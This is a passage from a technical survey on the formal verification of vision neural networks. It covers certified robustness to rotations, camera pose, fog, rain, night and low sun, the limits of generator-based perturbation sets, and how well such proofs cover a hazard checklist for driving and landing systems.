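| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
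| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel both ways | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59% | – | 18% | – | 3.73 s |
| TinyImageNet, scaling ±2% | 59% | – | 36% | – | 4.34 s |

TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and DeepG does not scale to it. The network in the last two rows had no special training for geometric changes. For the 5° rotations, 41 images are "correct" but not "certified". The network may fail on some of them when they are rotated, or the bounds may be too loose.

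The speed-up comes partly from hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepG was slower on their machine than in its original publication. Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on the CIFAR-10 rotation, with the same certified share of 65%. Compared with that time, Super-DeepG is about 10 times as fast, rather than 315 times. With a setting that uses only ten samples, it is about 40 times as fast and loses no certified images.

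Splitting the rotation range quickly proved more useful than fitting better lines. With pieces 6° wide, piecewise lines certified 91% of the MNIST images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With pieces 1° wide, Super-DeepG reached 98% and still took far less than the 28.3 seconds per image that Batten and colleagues report. A pixel's value has fewer kinks over a narrower range, so a single line fits most pixels well. Larger images need narrower pieces. To keep an edge pixel's movement as small as with 1° pieces on MNIST, a camera image 640 pixels wide needs pieces of about 0.04°, so the ±30° range takes nearly 1,400 pieces instead of 60.

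The Airbus and ONERA team wants to verify networks that detect runways in the LARD images, but all its experiments are on classification benchmarks. A classifier's answer should stay the same when the image rotates, but the correct box around a runway moves. If a runway lies 200 pixels from the image centre, a 5° rotation moves it by 17 pixels. If the runway is distant and its box measures 10 by 7 pixels, the correct boxes before and after the rotation don't overlap. A verifier would therefore have to compare the network's output with a box that moves with θ. Cohen and colleagues name object detection as their next step.

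Rotating a test image also brings in positions outside the photograph, which DeepG and the tool of Yang and colleagues fill with black by default. A real camera would see more of the scene there. The analyst can avoid the black corners by rotating a larger photograph and then cropping it. For a square image and rotations of up to 5°, the photograph has to be about 8% wider than the crop.

### Searching for the worst transformation

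When a network is too large for these tools, one can still search for failures without bounding any layer. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, which searches for the combination of rotation, scaling, horizontal shift and vertical shift that most reduces the correct class's lead over the others. GeoRobust runs the network at the centre of the parameter range, cuts the most promising regions into thirds, and repeats. The network can have any architecture, because the search uses only its outputs.

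The search takes a few seconds per image on average for a ResNet50 image classifier. Wang and colleagues compared 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, and that adding layers helped more than widening them.

A failure that GeoRobust finds is real, since it comes from an actual transformed image, but a run without failures is not a sound proof, despite the word "verifying" in the paper's title. The search is guaranteed to approach the worst case eventually if there is a limit on how fast the network's output can change, but real runs stop after a limited number of queries. GeoRobust then estimates a lower limit on the correct class's lead from the slopes between the points it has tried. If the output changes more steeply somewhere between those points, the estimate can be too high. Cohen and colleagues make the same objection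 to a 2025 method by Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio that also searches for the worst transformation.

### Which camera movements an image transformation can represent

Rotation, shift, scaling and shear act on a flat image, while the conditions in a safety analysis concern a camera in a three-dimensional scene. How closely an image transformation matches a camera movement depends on the movement. In the table, f is the focal length in pixels, Z is the distance from the camera to a scene point, measured along the viewing direction, and Δ is the distance the camera moves.

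| Camera movement | Effect on the image | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Roll about the viewing direction | Rotation about the image centre | None beyond the photograph |
| Small pitch or yaw | Roughly a shift, exactly a perspective warp | Focal length |
| Sideways or vertical move | Each point shifts by fΔ/Z pixels | Focal length and the distance to every point |
| Forward move | Each point's offset from the centre grows by the factor Z/(Z − Δ) | The distance to every point |

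Shifting the whole image equally approximates pitch and yaw fairly well near the middle of the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a yaw of 1° shifts the centre by 17 pixels but a point 500 pixels to the side by about 22, so a set of uniform shifts would misplace the outer point by up to 5 pixels. Computing the exact warp doesn't require knowing how far away objects are, because the camera rotates without changing position.

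When the camera changes position, near points move more in the image than distant ones, an effect called parallax. With the same focal length, moving the camera 0.1 metres sideways shifts a point 5 metres away by 20 pixels and a point 50 metres away by 2 pixels. No single shift of the whole image matches both points, so a proof over all such shifts up to 20 pixels doesn't cover this movement.

Scaling has the same limitation, since it represents a real movement only if everything in view is at about the same distance. The ±2% range from the benchmarks includes the enlargement caused by moving forward 0.1 metres towards an object 5 metres away, or 1 metre towards an object 50 metres away.

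Flat ground is an exception, because a point's height in the image determines its distance. If a level camera is at height h above a flat road, a road point y pixels below the horizon is fh/y away, and moving the camera sideways by Δ shifts the point by Δy/h pixels. The shift is proportional to y, so the movement shears the image about the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a move of 0.1 metres is a shear of 6.7%, which correctly shifts the road surface 5 metres away by 20 pixels and the surface 50 metres away by 2. A shear range of ±2%, which is common in the benchmarks, corresponds to only 3 centimetres of movement to either side.

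Durand and colleagues use a more general version of this relation, the homography, which connects any two views of a flat surface. It suits runways and road markings, but not cars and pedestrians, which rise above the surface and so shift in the image by a different amount from the road behind them.

### Building the runway into the verifier

If the scene contains little besides a known object, the analyst can replace the photograph with a formula for how the scene looks from any camera position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) did this for a neural network that controls an aircraft's landing. Santa Cruz and Shoukry reduced the runway to two straight edges, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. They could then compute where the ends of both edges appear in the image for any aircraft position and pitch, using the runway's dimensions, the focal length and the image resolution.

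Projecting the runway onto the image requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image, instead of in metres and degrees. Straight-line geometry is then enough to draw the image. A pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses one of its four sides and 0 otherwise, and ReLUs can test this exactly. The weights of the resulting network are set by hand rather than trained. They placed this network in front of the controller, so that the combined network turns the aircraft's state into a control command.

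They then divided the possible views into 4,096 regions. They used a model of the aircraft's motion to work out how much the command could vary within a region before the aircraft might reach an unsafe state. An ordinary verifier checked whether the combined network stayed within that limit, which took 76 seconds per region on average. They concluded that the controller was safe.

This is a stronger kind of result than a proof about one photograph, because it covers a range of aircraft states and the motion that follows. But the motion analysis covered only 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds of flight, and the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The drawing network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, which is 17,408 per edge at this size and would be about 21 million at 640 by 480 pixels.

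The analyst must know the runway's exact geometry and the camera's parameters. The image can contain only the runway, with no grass, shadows or tyre marks, and each pixel is either black or white. Santa Cruz and Shoukry name the lack of sensor noise as a limitation.

### Estimating the camera's position with a guaranteed error

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the idea to any flat object made of polygons, such as a stop sign or a taxiway marking. Its geometric generative model draws the object's black-and-white image from the six values of the camera's pose, three for position and three for orientation. As in the runway network, the model's parameters come from the object's shape and the camera rather than from training.

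They use the model to train a network that works in the opposite direction and estimates the pose from an image. To certify this estimator, they test it on images from a regular grid of poses and then bound its error between the grid points:

error ≤ (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here η is the grid spacing and ε is the largest error on the grid. L₁ limits how fast the drawn image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image, so their product limits how fast the estimate changes with the pose. The 1 accounts for the change in the true pose.

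The remaining term, δ, is needed because an image has a finite number of pixels. Two slightly different poses can produce identical images, which no estimator can tell apart. The guarantee requires such poses to lie within δ of each other. A plain octagon doesn't meet this requirement because it looks the same after every 45° of roll. For such an object, the analyst has to exclude the ambiguous orientations from the certified range.

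Suppose η and δ are both 0.02 on a common scale for position and angle, L₁L₂ is 4 and the largest grid error is 0.1. The certified error is then 0.04 × 5 + 0.1 = 0.3, three times the largest grid error. A finer grid reduces the difference between the two errors, but halving the spacing in all six parameters takes 64 times as many images.

The pose ranges of the landing ODD could define the region that such a certificate covers, provided the whole marking stays in view. The analyst must also know the marking's exact shape and limit how many pixels may differ from the ideal drawing. Worn paint, snow or glare can push the black-and-white image past this limit, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Santa Cruz and colleagues handle scenes with other objects by first isolating the target with a certified detector. They also report that an estimator stayed within its certified error on images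 of a traffic sign taken with an event camera, which records changes in brightness.

### Smoothing over camera motion

Randomised smoothing can also use random camera poses instead of random pixel noise or brightness. The same argument works for sideways movement because two moves along the same line add up to a single move. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres and the network classifies all 1,000 copies the same way, the earlier brightness calculation gives a guarantee for moves of up to 0.25 metres.

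The difficulty is making the copies. If the camera only turns, a program can warp the captured photograph, but a proof has to allow for the slight blur that each interpolation adds. If the camera changes position, the program needs the distance to every visible point, for example from a dense laser scan. It needs these distances whenever the smoothed classifier runs, not just during certification, because the classifier makes new copies of every image it receives.

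Even exact distances are not enough if one object partly hides another. If an object is 5 metres away, the background is 50 metres away and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 0.25 metres sideways shifts the object by 50 pixels and the background by 5. This uncovers a strip of background up to 45 pixels wide. The photograph does not show this strip, so someone has to scan or photograph the scene from other positions beforehand.

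## What can be done when no formula describes the condition?

Falling snow, a wet road at dusk and the shadow of a hillside have no short formula like those for haze or blur, but an analyst can still build a perturbation set for them from example images. The analyst can either train a neural network, called a generator, to produce the changed images, and then have the verifier check the generator and the tested network together, or render the same view twice in a simulator, once in clear weather and once with the condition present, and blend the two images.

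### A generator in front of the network

A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator that also receives the reference image x. It trains on pairs of clean and changed images and learns to reproduce the changed image from the clean one and a code. For each x, it also learns the average μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x) of the matching codes. The perturbation set is

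S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : the length of z is at most δ },

where G is the generator and z is the code's offset from its average, in standard deviations. This is the general form g(x, k) again, with z as the parameter. The verifier treats G and the tested network as one long network, in which the few numbers in z are the only unknowns.

The limit δ has no physical unit, so an ODD doesn't give its value. The same δ can also mean more snow in one photograph than in another, because σ(x) depends on the image and the generator. Verifiers can handle only small limits. If the codes follow the standard normal distribution the method assumes, δ = 0.5 covers 38% of them when a code is a single number and 12% when it is a pair.

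Most image generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each pixel value needs its own sigmoid, so a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072. A verifier can represent a ReLU exactly by splitting it into two straight pieces, but a sigmoid is curved, so straight-line bounds always leave a gap. For example, if a sigmoid's input runs from −4 to 4, a typical upper line allows an output of 0.60 at input 0, where the true value is 0.50. Because of this gap, the verifier may report a counterexample that the generator cannot produce.

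Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where such a counterexample appears. Their program checks whether each sigmoid's output lies on the true curve and, if it doesn't, adds a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve at that input. In the example, this bound is 0.5 + 0.12v for negative inputs v and 0.5 + 0.25v for positive ones, which rules out the value 0.60. The program repeats this until it proves the property, finds a genuine counterexample or runs out of time.

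For fog, the gain was modest. With one generator and classifier, the largest δ the method could prove rose from 0.273 to 0.287 on average, and the proofs took 141 seconds instead of 34. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method certified with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
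| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

Each row of the table has its own generator with its own scale for δ, so the table cannot show that fog is far more dangerous to this classifier than brightness. The images without a certificate also include some on which the verifier ran out of time.

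Wu and colleagues made the changed training images with an adapted version of a standard program for corrupting photographs, so their generator learned to imitate computer-made fog rather than real fog, despite the paper's title. The experiments show that a verifier can handle a generator of this size, but they provide no evidence that the generator's output resembles real weather.

In their MNIST experiments with shear, two training methods gave nearly the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%. But at δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0% of images for the first and 73.8% for the second. Testing on a sample of generated images was therefore a poor guide to robustness over the whole set. A classifier trained on varied images of the expected kind did best, with 86.6%.

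### Rain and fog along a line

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, reduced the perturbation set to a line segment in the space of latent codes. Their tool, GCert, represents each change to an image as a direction in that space, and a strength determines how far the code moves in that direction. They want each direction to change only one thing (independence) and to change it gradually (continuity).

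For weather, GCert uses a separate generator for each condition, with the strength as an extra input. The training images come from two collections, such as sunny streets and rainy streets. One generator turns sunny pictures into rainy ones and a second does the reverse, and the training penalises them when converting a picture and then converting it back doesn't restore the original. This method doesn't need photographs of the same place in both conditions, which are expensive to collect, but it also never compares the generated rainy version of a street with a real photograph of that street in the rain.

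Ordinary generators can change an image abruptly after a tiny change in the input code. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the intermediate images on the shortest path between the two end images. If distance is measured in pixels, that path is a straight-line blend of the two. The penalty therefore pulls the image for "half as much rain" towards an average of the dry and rainy images, even if lighter rain actually looks different.

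A line segment is convenient to verify because layers made of linear operations and ReLUs turn it into a chain of shorter segments, which a program can compute exactly. Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced the final sigmoid of some generators with ReLUs that limit values to between 0 and 1. For rotation, shift and scaling on MNIST, exact certification took less than 4 seconds per image.

Their driving experiment was larger and gave up this exactness. It used 500 dashcam images of 256 by 128 pixels and a network that predicts the steering angle. An incomplete verifier tried to prove that the network keeps its steering decision at three strengths of each weather filter:

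| Filter | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% certified | 80.3% certified | 70.9% certified |
| Fog | 96.2% certified | 75.2% certified | 61.7% certified |

At strength 0.8, more than a third of the fog images have no certificate. The network may have changed its decision on them, or the bounds may have been too loose, and the figures don't distinguish between these cases. The 0.8 setting also doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres.

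Yuan and colleagues also argue that the segment covers every changed image. The argument relies on continuity holding everywhere, but training only encourages it at sampled points. For geometric changes, they checked 10,000 sampled cases and found no violation, which is good evidence but not proof. More importantly, "changed images" here means only those the generator can produce.

### What a proof about generated images is worth

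The main objection to learned sets is that the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and a photograph of real snow may not be among them.

Wu and colleagues accept the limitation but argue that the method is still useful because the developer can inspect the counterexample when a proof fails. If it is a plausible snowy street, the tested network has a fault, but if it is a meaningless smear, the generator needs more training data. They also say that formal specifications often differ from reality, and they want people to review the generated images as part of the process, much as verification teams in industry revise specifications with product teams.

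This reply helps only when the proof fails, because a successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect. A generator that produces too little variation makes the proof easier. In the extreme case, if the generator always returned the clear photograph, whatever its code, every correctly classified image would pass.

Wu and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that applies to this type of generator if the training loss is low enough. With high probability, some code of length at most α then produces an image within a distance β of the real changed image, where α and β are small. They concede that the conditions may not hold in practice. Even when they do, the result places the real image only near the perturbation set. A network's answer can change over that distance, so the analyst would have to add a ball of radius β around every generated image and verify the enlarged set.

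Yuan and colleagues reply that no verification tool covers properties outside its specification. They say users can add a missing change by training the generator on a few dozen more images, but this works only if users know which change is missing.

Formulas can also misrepresent a condition. The uniform haze formula is wrong for a street in fog because it leaves out distance, but a reader can see that omission in the formula itself. A trained generator's omissions are spread over its weights, so finding them requires comparing its output with real images.

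### Generators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to give the generator's inputs a clearer meaning or to measure its errors. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a network that detects wildfires, uses a generator for blur, a condition that does have a formula. The manufacturer supplied an analytical model, but it contains nonlinear operations that current verifiers cannot process, so the developers trained a small network to imitate it. This network turns four parameters into a 5-by-5-pixel patch, a fixed layer inserts the patch into a background image, and the detector processes the result.

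Because the original model is available, the developers can measure the generator's error at any setting, which is impossible for snow. *veriFIRE* describes this error as negligible compared with the sensor's own noise. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but an error smaller than the noise can still affect a proof if the network is close to its decision boundary.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* verifies a controller over a range of road views rather than variations of a single photograph. Its method, SEVIN, trains a variational autoencoder on driving images from the CARLA simulator, collects the codes of images that call for similar steering, and finds the smallest convex region containing them. The autoencoder's decoder turns every code in this region into a road view, and the verifier checks that the controller's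 steering stays within the intended range. For robustness, SEVIN retrains the autoencoder on images with motion blur or with brightness changes of up to 0.2 in either direction.

This covers views that nobody recorded, but it assumes that the controller reacts almost identically to an image and its reconstruction, with a target difference of about 1%. It also assumes that every code between those of, say, two gentle right turns calls for a gentle right turn. The region leaves out unusual images because it uses only codes within two standard deviations of the average. In one dimension, that would include 95% of a bell curve. SEVIN's codes can have eight dimensions, and if they spread equally in all directions, only 14% lie that close to the centre. SEVIN enlarges the region slightly to allow for edge cases.

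*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) ties the latent numbers to physical quantities. For each state of the vehicle, the possible images then correspond to a box of environmental conditions, which is much closer to how limits are written in an ODD. An earlier model of this kind produced only one image per state, so it had no environmental variation to verify. The method analyzes the whole loop of camera, controller and vehicle instead of single images. The paper states that its guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model matches that system.

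*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses that condition directly. It combines the verification of a system with the validation of the perception model the system relies on. The combined model is an interval Markov decision process, which describes how a system moves between states and gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of one number. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and is designed to adapt to conditions that differ from those in the original data. It is weaker than a proof for every image but easier to connect with measurements.

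### Two renders and a blend

A simulator removes the need to train a generator, because it can show the same road in different weather without moving the camera. In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues used the CARLA simulator in this way to verify steering networks. The simulated car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour on a highway, in both directions, and on a 2.3-kilometre lap on an urban arterial with tighter bends. The network set the steering five times per second using images from one front camera.

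Each road has two networks. The clear-trained network was trained only on clear weather, while the mixed-trained one was also trained on fog, night and low sun. To keep them small enough for a verifier, each was trained to imitate a larger network that had already been trained to drive. The smaller networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. At the same number of ReLUs, extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so it was better to add neurons to each layer than to add layers.

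At each selected camera pose, the simulator rendered a clear image and a degraded one. The perturbation set contains all blends of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

This blend is the uniform haze formula with a rendered picture in place of the single haze colour. It is linear in the strength s, so it needs one extra layer with one unknown. Cropping and shrinking the camera image are also linear, so blending the small network inputs gives the same result as blending the full-size renders first.

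Ghalan and colleagues came to this set after abandoning three other options:

- **An analytic fog model.** As described earlier, Koschmieder's law matched the simulator's images (R² = 0.848) but not the network's reaction to them. Analytic models of night failed the same way.
- **Real photographs.** A public collection pairs street scenes in bad weather with clear views of the same places. The pictures in a pair come from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene differ along with the weather, and a blend would mix all three.
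- **Rain.** CARLA draws rain with a random element that changes over time, which two fixed images cannot represent.

The blend passes the test that the fog formula failed, but only at its two endpoints, where it is identical to the rendered images. For the strengths in between, the study does not compare the network's response to the blend with its response to fog rendered at a lower density.

### From single images to a lap

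The study applies the steering limit derived earlier, 0.0120 of the full range, to the average error along the route. At each pose p, the verifier bounds the difference Δ_p(s_p) between the steering on the blended image and on the clear one. The network passes if the average over all P poses stays within the limit,

|(1/P) Σ Δ_p(s_p)| ≤ 0.0120,

for every choice of strengths, where each pose may have a different one. The arterial has 133 poses, about 14 metres apart.

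The average is a sum of separate contributions, so the verifier can treat each pose separately and combine the worst results. For each pose, it splits the range of s into 16 pieces. With only four, one bound was 1.07 times the limit. Verifying each case takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, which is about as long as it takes to drive it.

Ten strengths at each of 133 poses make 10¹³³ combinations, which are impossible to drive, as Ghalan and colleagues point out. They also call the combinations impossible to sample, but a tester with the captured images can find the worst one in 1,330 runs of the network. Like the verifier, the tester can treat each pose separately, because the worst combination is the worst strength at each pose. The proof's advantage over this test is that it also covers the strengths between the ten tested.

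### Proof compared with driving

The researchers drove three laps for each case and recorded how far the car moved from the centre of its lane. It can move up to 0.67 metres before it leaves the lane. The table gives the largest distance and the verifier's result for each case. There is nothing to prove in clear weather because the clear image is the reference.

| Road and network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
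|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

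The verification and driving results agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. The six highway results are weak evidence because Ghalan and colleagues fitted T, the assumed duration of a steering error, to the highway laps, which partly explains the agreement there.

The arterial is the better test because the constant was left unchanged there. The two methods agree in four of the six cases. Only one of the six is certified, the mixed-trained network in low sun, so the evidence that a certificate predicts safe driving on a new road is a single case. That car used its entire margin of 0.67 metres. At night, the same network stayed closer to the centre than in clear weather, but it was not certified.

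The certificate bounds only the average steering error that the weather adds. How badly the car steers at its worst moment also depends on how well the network steers in clear weather and on where along the road the errors occur.

### Why two safe cases failed the proof

The mixed-trained network drove the arterial road safely in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify either case. Ghalan and colleagues found actual assignments of strengths to poses for which the average error reaches 1.179 times the limit in fog and 1.210 times at night. The perturbation sets contain these assignments, so no sound verifier could have certified either set, however tight its bounds.

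Each simulated lap uses the same strength throughout, and the search found no single strength that breaks the limit. The damaging assignments vary the strength from pose to pose so that the steering is always pushed in the same direction. Real fog varies along a road, but it doesn't thicken and clear every 14 metres in whatever pattern harms the network most.

The set therefore has a fault similar to the pixel ball's. It lets neighbouring poses change independently, as the ball does with neighbouring pixels. An analyst could limit how much the strength changes from one pose to the next, which would still allow fog banks. The poses would then no longer be separate problems, so the calculation would be harder.

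### Failures between the test cases

The paper takes its title from the result for the clear-trained network on the arterial. The table shows the network's average steering error as a multiple of the limit, with one strength for the whole lap.

| Condition | Error at full strength | Largest error found | Strength at the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

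This network would have passed verification if only the two rendered conditions had been checked. Such peaks are possible because a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in s, and its slope can change whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

Ghalan and colleagues say that these peaks explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, but the laps took place at full strength, where the average error was within the limit, so something else was the cause. A long error in one bend can cancel out in a lap's average if the steering errs the other way elsewhere. Also, once the car starts to drift, its camera views the road from positions that the captured images may not include. Whatever the cause, these laps show that a network can satisfy the steering limit in a condition and still steer the car out of its lane.

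Nobody has yet run driving tests at the intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence for failures between the test cases preliminary and plan a driving campaign.

The fog peak on the arterial also depends on the fitted constant T. The steering limit is proportional to 1/T², so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds lowers the peak from 1.01 to 0.99. The highway verdicts stay the same over a range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time, so the highway data fit 1.5 and 1.85 seconds equally well. At 1.5 seconds, the limit is 52% higher and the fog peak falls to 0.66. The damaging assignments for the mixed-trained network fall to 0.78 and 0.80, so they would no longer rule out a certificate. Of these four arterial results, only the low-sun peak, at 1.23, would still exceed the limit.

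The mixed-trained arterial network may not be typical either. In a further experiment, Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 such networks and drove 83 laps under a stricter requirement than in the main study. None of the 16 passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. Changing the network's size or the image resolution did not solve the problem, so they attribute it to the road, where the sharpest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway.

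### A blend is not thinner fog

By Koschmieder's law, a blend at strength 0.41 doesn't look like any real, lighter fog, although all of these intermediate results assume that it does. Halving the blend's strength halves the haze fraction of every pixel, whereas halving the fog's density reduces the haze by different proportions at different distances. The table shows which real fog would produce the haze in the halfway blend when the full-strength image has a visibility of 200 metres.

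| Distance to the object | Haze at full strength | Haze in the halfway blend | Visibility that gives this haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.18 | 0.09 | 420 m |
| 50 m | 0.62 | 0.31 | 520 m |
| 100 m | 0.86 | 0.43 | 700 m |
| 200 m | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1,160 m |

The halfway blend matches a visibility of about 520 metres for points 50 metres away and about 700 metres for points 100 metres away, so no single fog matches it at both distances. In real fog with a visibility of 520 metres, a dark object 100 metres away would be about 15 grey levels paler than in the blend. The blend keeps at least half of an object's contrast at any distance, while real fog eventually hides the object. Unless everything in view is at the same distance, a proof over the blend covers the clear image and the full fog but none of the uniform fogs in between.

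For fog, extra renders would largely close this gap. The analyst can render the road at visibilities of 800, 400, 267 and 200 metres, which are equal steps in fog density, and blend only between neighbouring renders. For the dark object at 100 metres, the largest difference between a blend and real fog of the corresponding density then drops from about 30 grey levels to fewer than 4. The verifier must run four queries instead of one.

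Blending works less well for night and low sun. The simulator's night images include the light of the car's headlights, so a halfway blend shows a half-lit road with headlights at half strength, whereas a real car's headlights at dusk are either on or off.

The study's "low sun" is a sun angle at which the terrain puts the whole arterial in shadow. A hazard analysis would associate low sun with glare, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work. A blend at strength 0.60 dims the road evenly, but as the real sun sinks, the edge of the shadow moves across the road, with full sun on one side and full shade on the other. The low-sun failure at this strength, 1.87 times the limit, may therefore concern an image that would not occur on a clear evening. More renders would help less than with fog, because a blend of two shadow positions contains two faint edges instead of one sharp edge between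 them. Checking whether the failure is real requires rendering the road at intermediate sun angles and having the network drive it.

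## How much of the identified variation do the verifiable sets cover?

Hu and colleagues published the only available count that links a hazard list to image changes. They chose transformations for their experiment on human vision from the CV-HAZOP checklist, which had grown from 947 entries in its first version to 1,470. They kept 954 of the 1,470 entries (65%) as safety-related hazards that a change to an image could represent. They removed entries about the vision algorithm, which change the software rather than the image; entries about the number of observers, which involve several cameras; and entries about time, which a single image can't show.

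They then examined 50 transformations from two software collections for altering photographs. Of these, 45 matched a hazard in the checklist, and 31 of those had continuously variable strength. They used eight in the experiment, one per checklist entry.

### What the count measures

An image change could in principle represent 65% of the hazards, whether or not anyone has written a formula for them. Of the 50 transformations examined, 45 (90%) correspond to some hazard, but this figure does not measure how many hazards have a transformation.

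Their published list, *Transformations Collection*, allows a better estimate because it assigns 26 of the transformations to a location and parameter in the checklist. These 26 involve only seven of the checklist's 52 parameters: the intensity and spectrum of light sources, the transparency and texture of the medium, and the camera's focusing, sensor quality and quantisation. This also explains why Hu and colleagues used eight transformations. They chose one for each of the seven parameters and added colour jitter, which combines three of them. An "entry" in their selection is therefore a whole parameter, not one of the 1,470 numbered rows.

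Six of the seven parameters account for a total of 140 rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, and quantisation adds a few dozen. Even if the eight transformations represented all of these rows, they would cover only about an eighth of the checklist.

The tested sets cover much less of the identified variation than a count of parameters suggests. Fog, snow, frost and frosted glass all come under the texture of the medium, so the experiment used only frost to represent all four. The list puts rain and sun flare under the same two parameters as brightness and contrast, so Hu and colleagues tested neither rain nor sun flare. For those two parameters, they only changed the brightness and contrast of whole images, but a count of parameters would still treat sun flare as covered.

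Another analyst might also classify the transformations differently. The checklist puts the fog effect (row 254) under particles rather than texture. The list puts motion blur under focusing, but row 904 of the checklist attributes it to an observer that moves faster than expected. "Faster" is a guide word for time, so an analyst who removed every row about time would discard motion blur, even though it is clearly visible in a single image.

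The count is too low in one respect, because the list omits rotations, shifts and changes of viewpoint. Verifiers can handle several such movements, and the checklist has 62 rows on the camera's position and orientation. Hu and colleagues could not easily have included these movements because their measure of visual change suits transformations that locally weaken the image signal or add noise to it, not ones that move objects within the image.

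Partial occlusion, shadows and dirt on the lens also have rows in the checklist, and none of the three reasons for removal applies to them. Yet no transformation in the experiment represents them. The list includes a random shadow effect, but Hu and colleagues rejected it as "not realistic".

Finally, the percentage of rows covered is a poor measure of risk because it does not show what share of driving hours or accidents the sets cover. The polarisation and coherence of light sources take up 20 rows, while fog has only one, and many rows just refer to another row. A hazard's importance also depends on where a system operates. Hu and colleagues give the example of heavy snow, which matters less for cars in the tropics.

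### Twelve conditions and their sets

Comparing conditions one by one is more useful, so the table lists twelve that an analysis of a road or runway system might name. "Yes" means that a verifier has proved some property for at least one network on some images. The proof may not cover the whole condition.

| Condition | Set used | Formally verified? | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Uniform haze, blend of two renders, or trained generator | Yes | Distance (haze), lighter uniform fogs (blend), anything the generator did not learn |
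| Rain | Trained generator | Yes, on dashcam images | Any link to a rainfall rate, anything the generator did not learn |
| Snow | Trained generator, in principle | None known | Flakes close to the lens, snow-covered markings |
| Night | Blend of two renders | Yes, in a simulator | Dusk with headlights fully on |
| Low sun | Blend of two renders | Yes, in a simulator | Glare, the moving edge of a shadow |
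| Glare | None | None known | Saturated areas, reflections in the lens, blooming |
| Shadow | Only the low-sun blend | Only for a road entirely in shade | Shadows with an edge across the road |
| Lens dirt | None | None known | Blurred patches, patterns on the sensor |
| Occlusion | Changes inside a box around one object | Yes | Occluding objects with other shapes or positions |
| Sensor noise | Pixel ball, or a separate limit for each pixel | Yes | Rare errors beyond the limit |
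| Blur | Blend of blur kernels | Yes | Shorter streaks, blur that varies across the image |
| Camera pose | Rotation, shift, scaling or a computed view of a flat object | Yes, mostly on small images | Parallax, areas outside the photograph |

Eight of the twelve conditions have some kind of proof, and shadow has one only in a special case. The remaining variation is uncovered for four reasons. A condition may have no set, the proved range may be smaller than the ODD's, the proof may not cover combinations of conditions, or the system may encounter scenes missing from the reference images.

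### Conditions without a set

Glare, lens dirt and partial shadows each affect only part of the image, and their effect on the network depends on where they fall. Most of the formulas used so far apply one rule to the whole image, but verifiers can handle local effects too.

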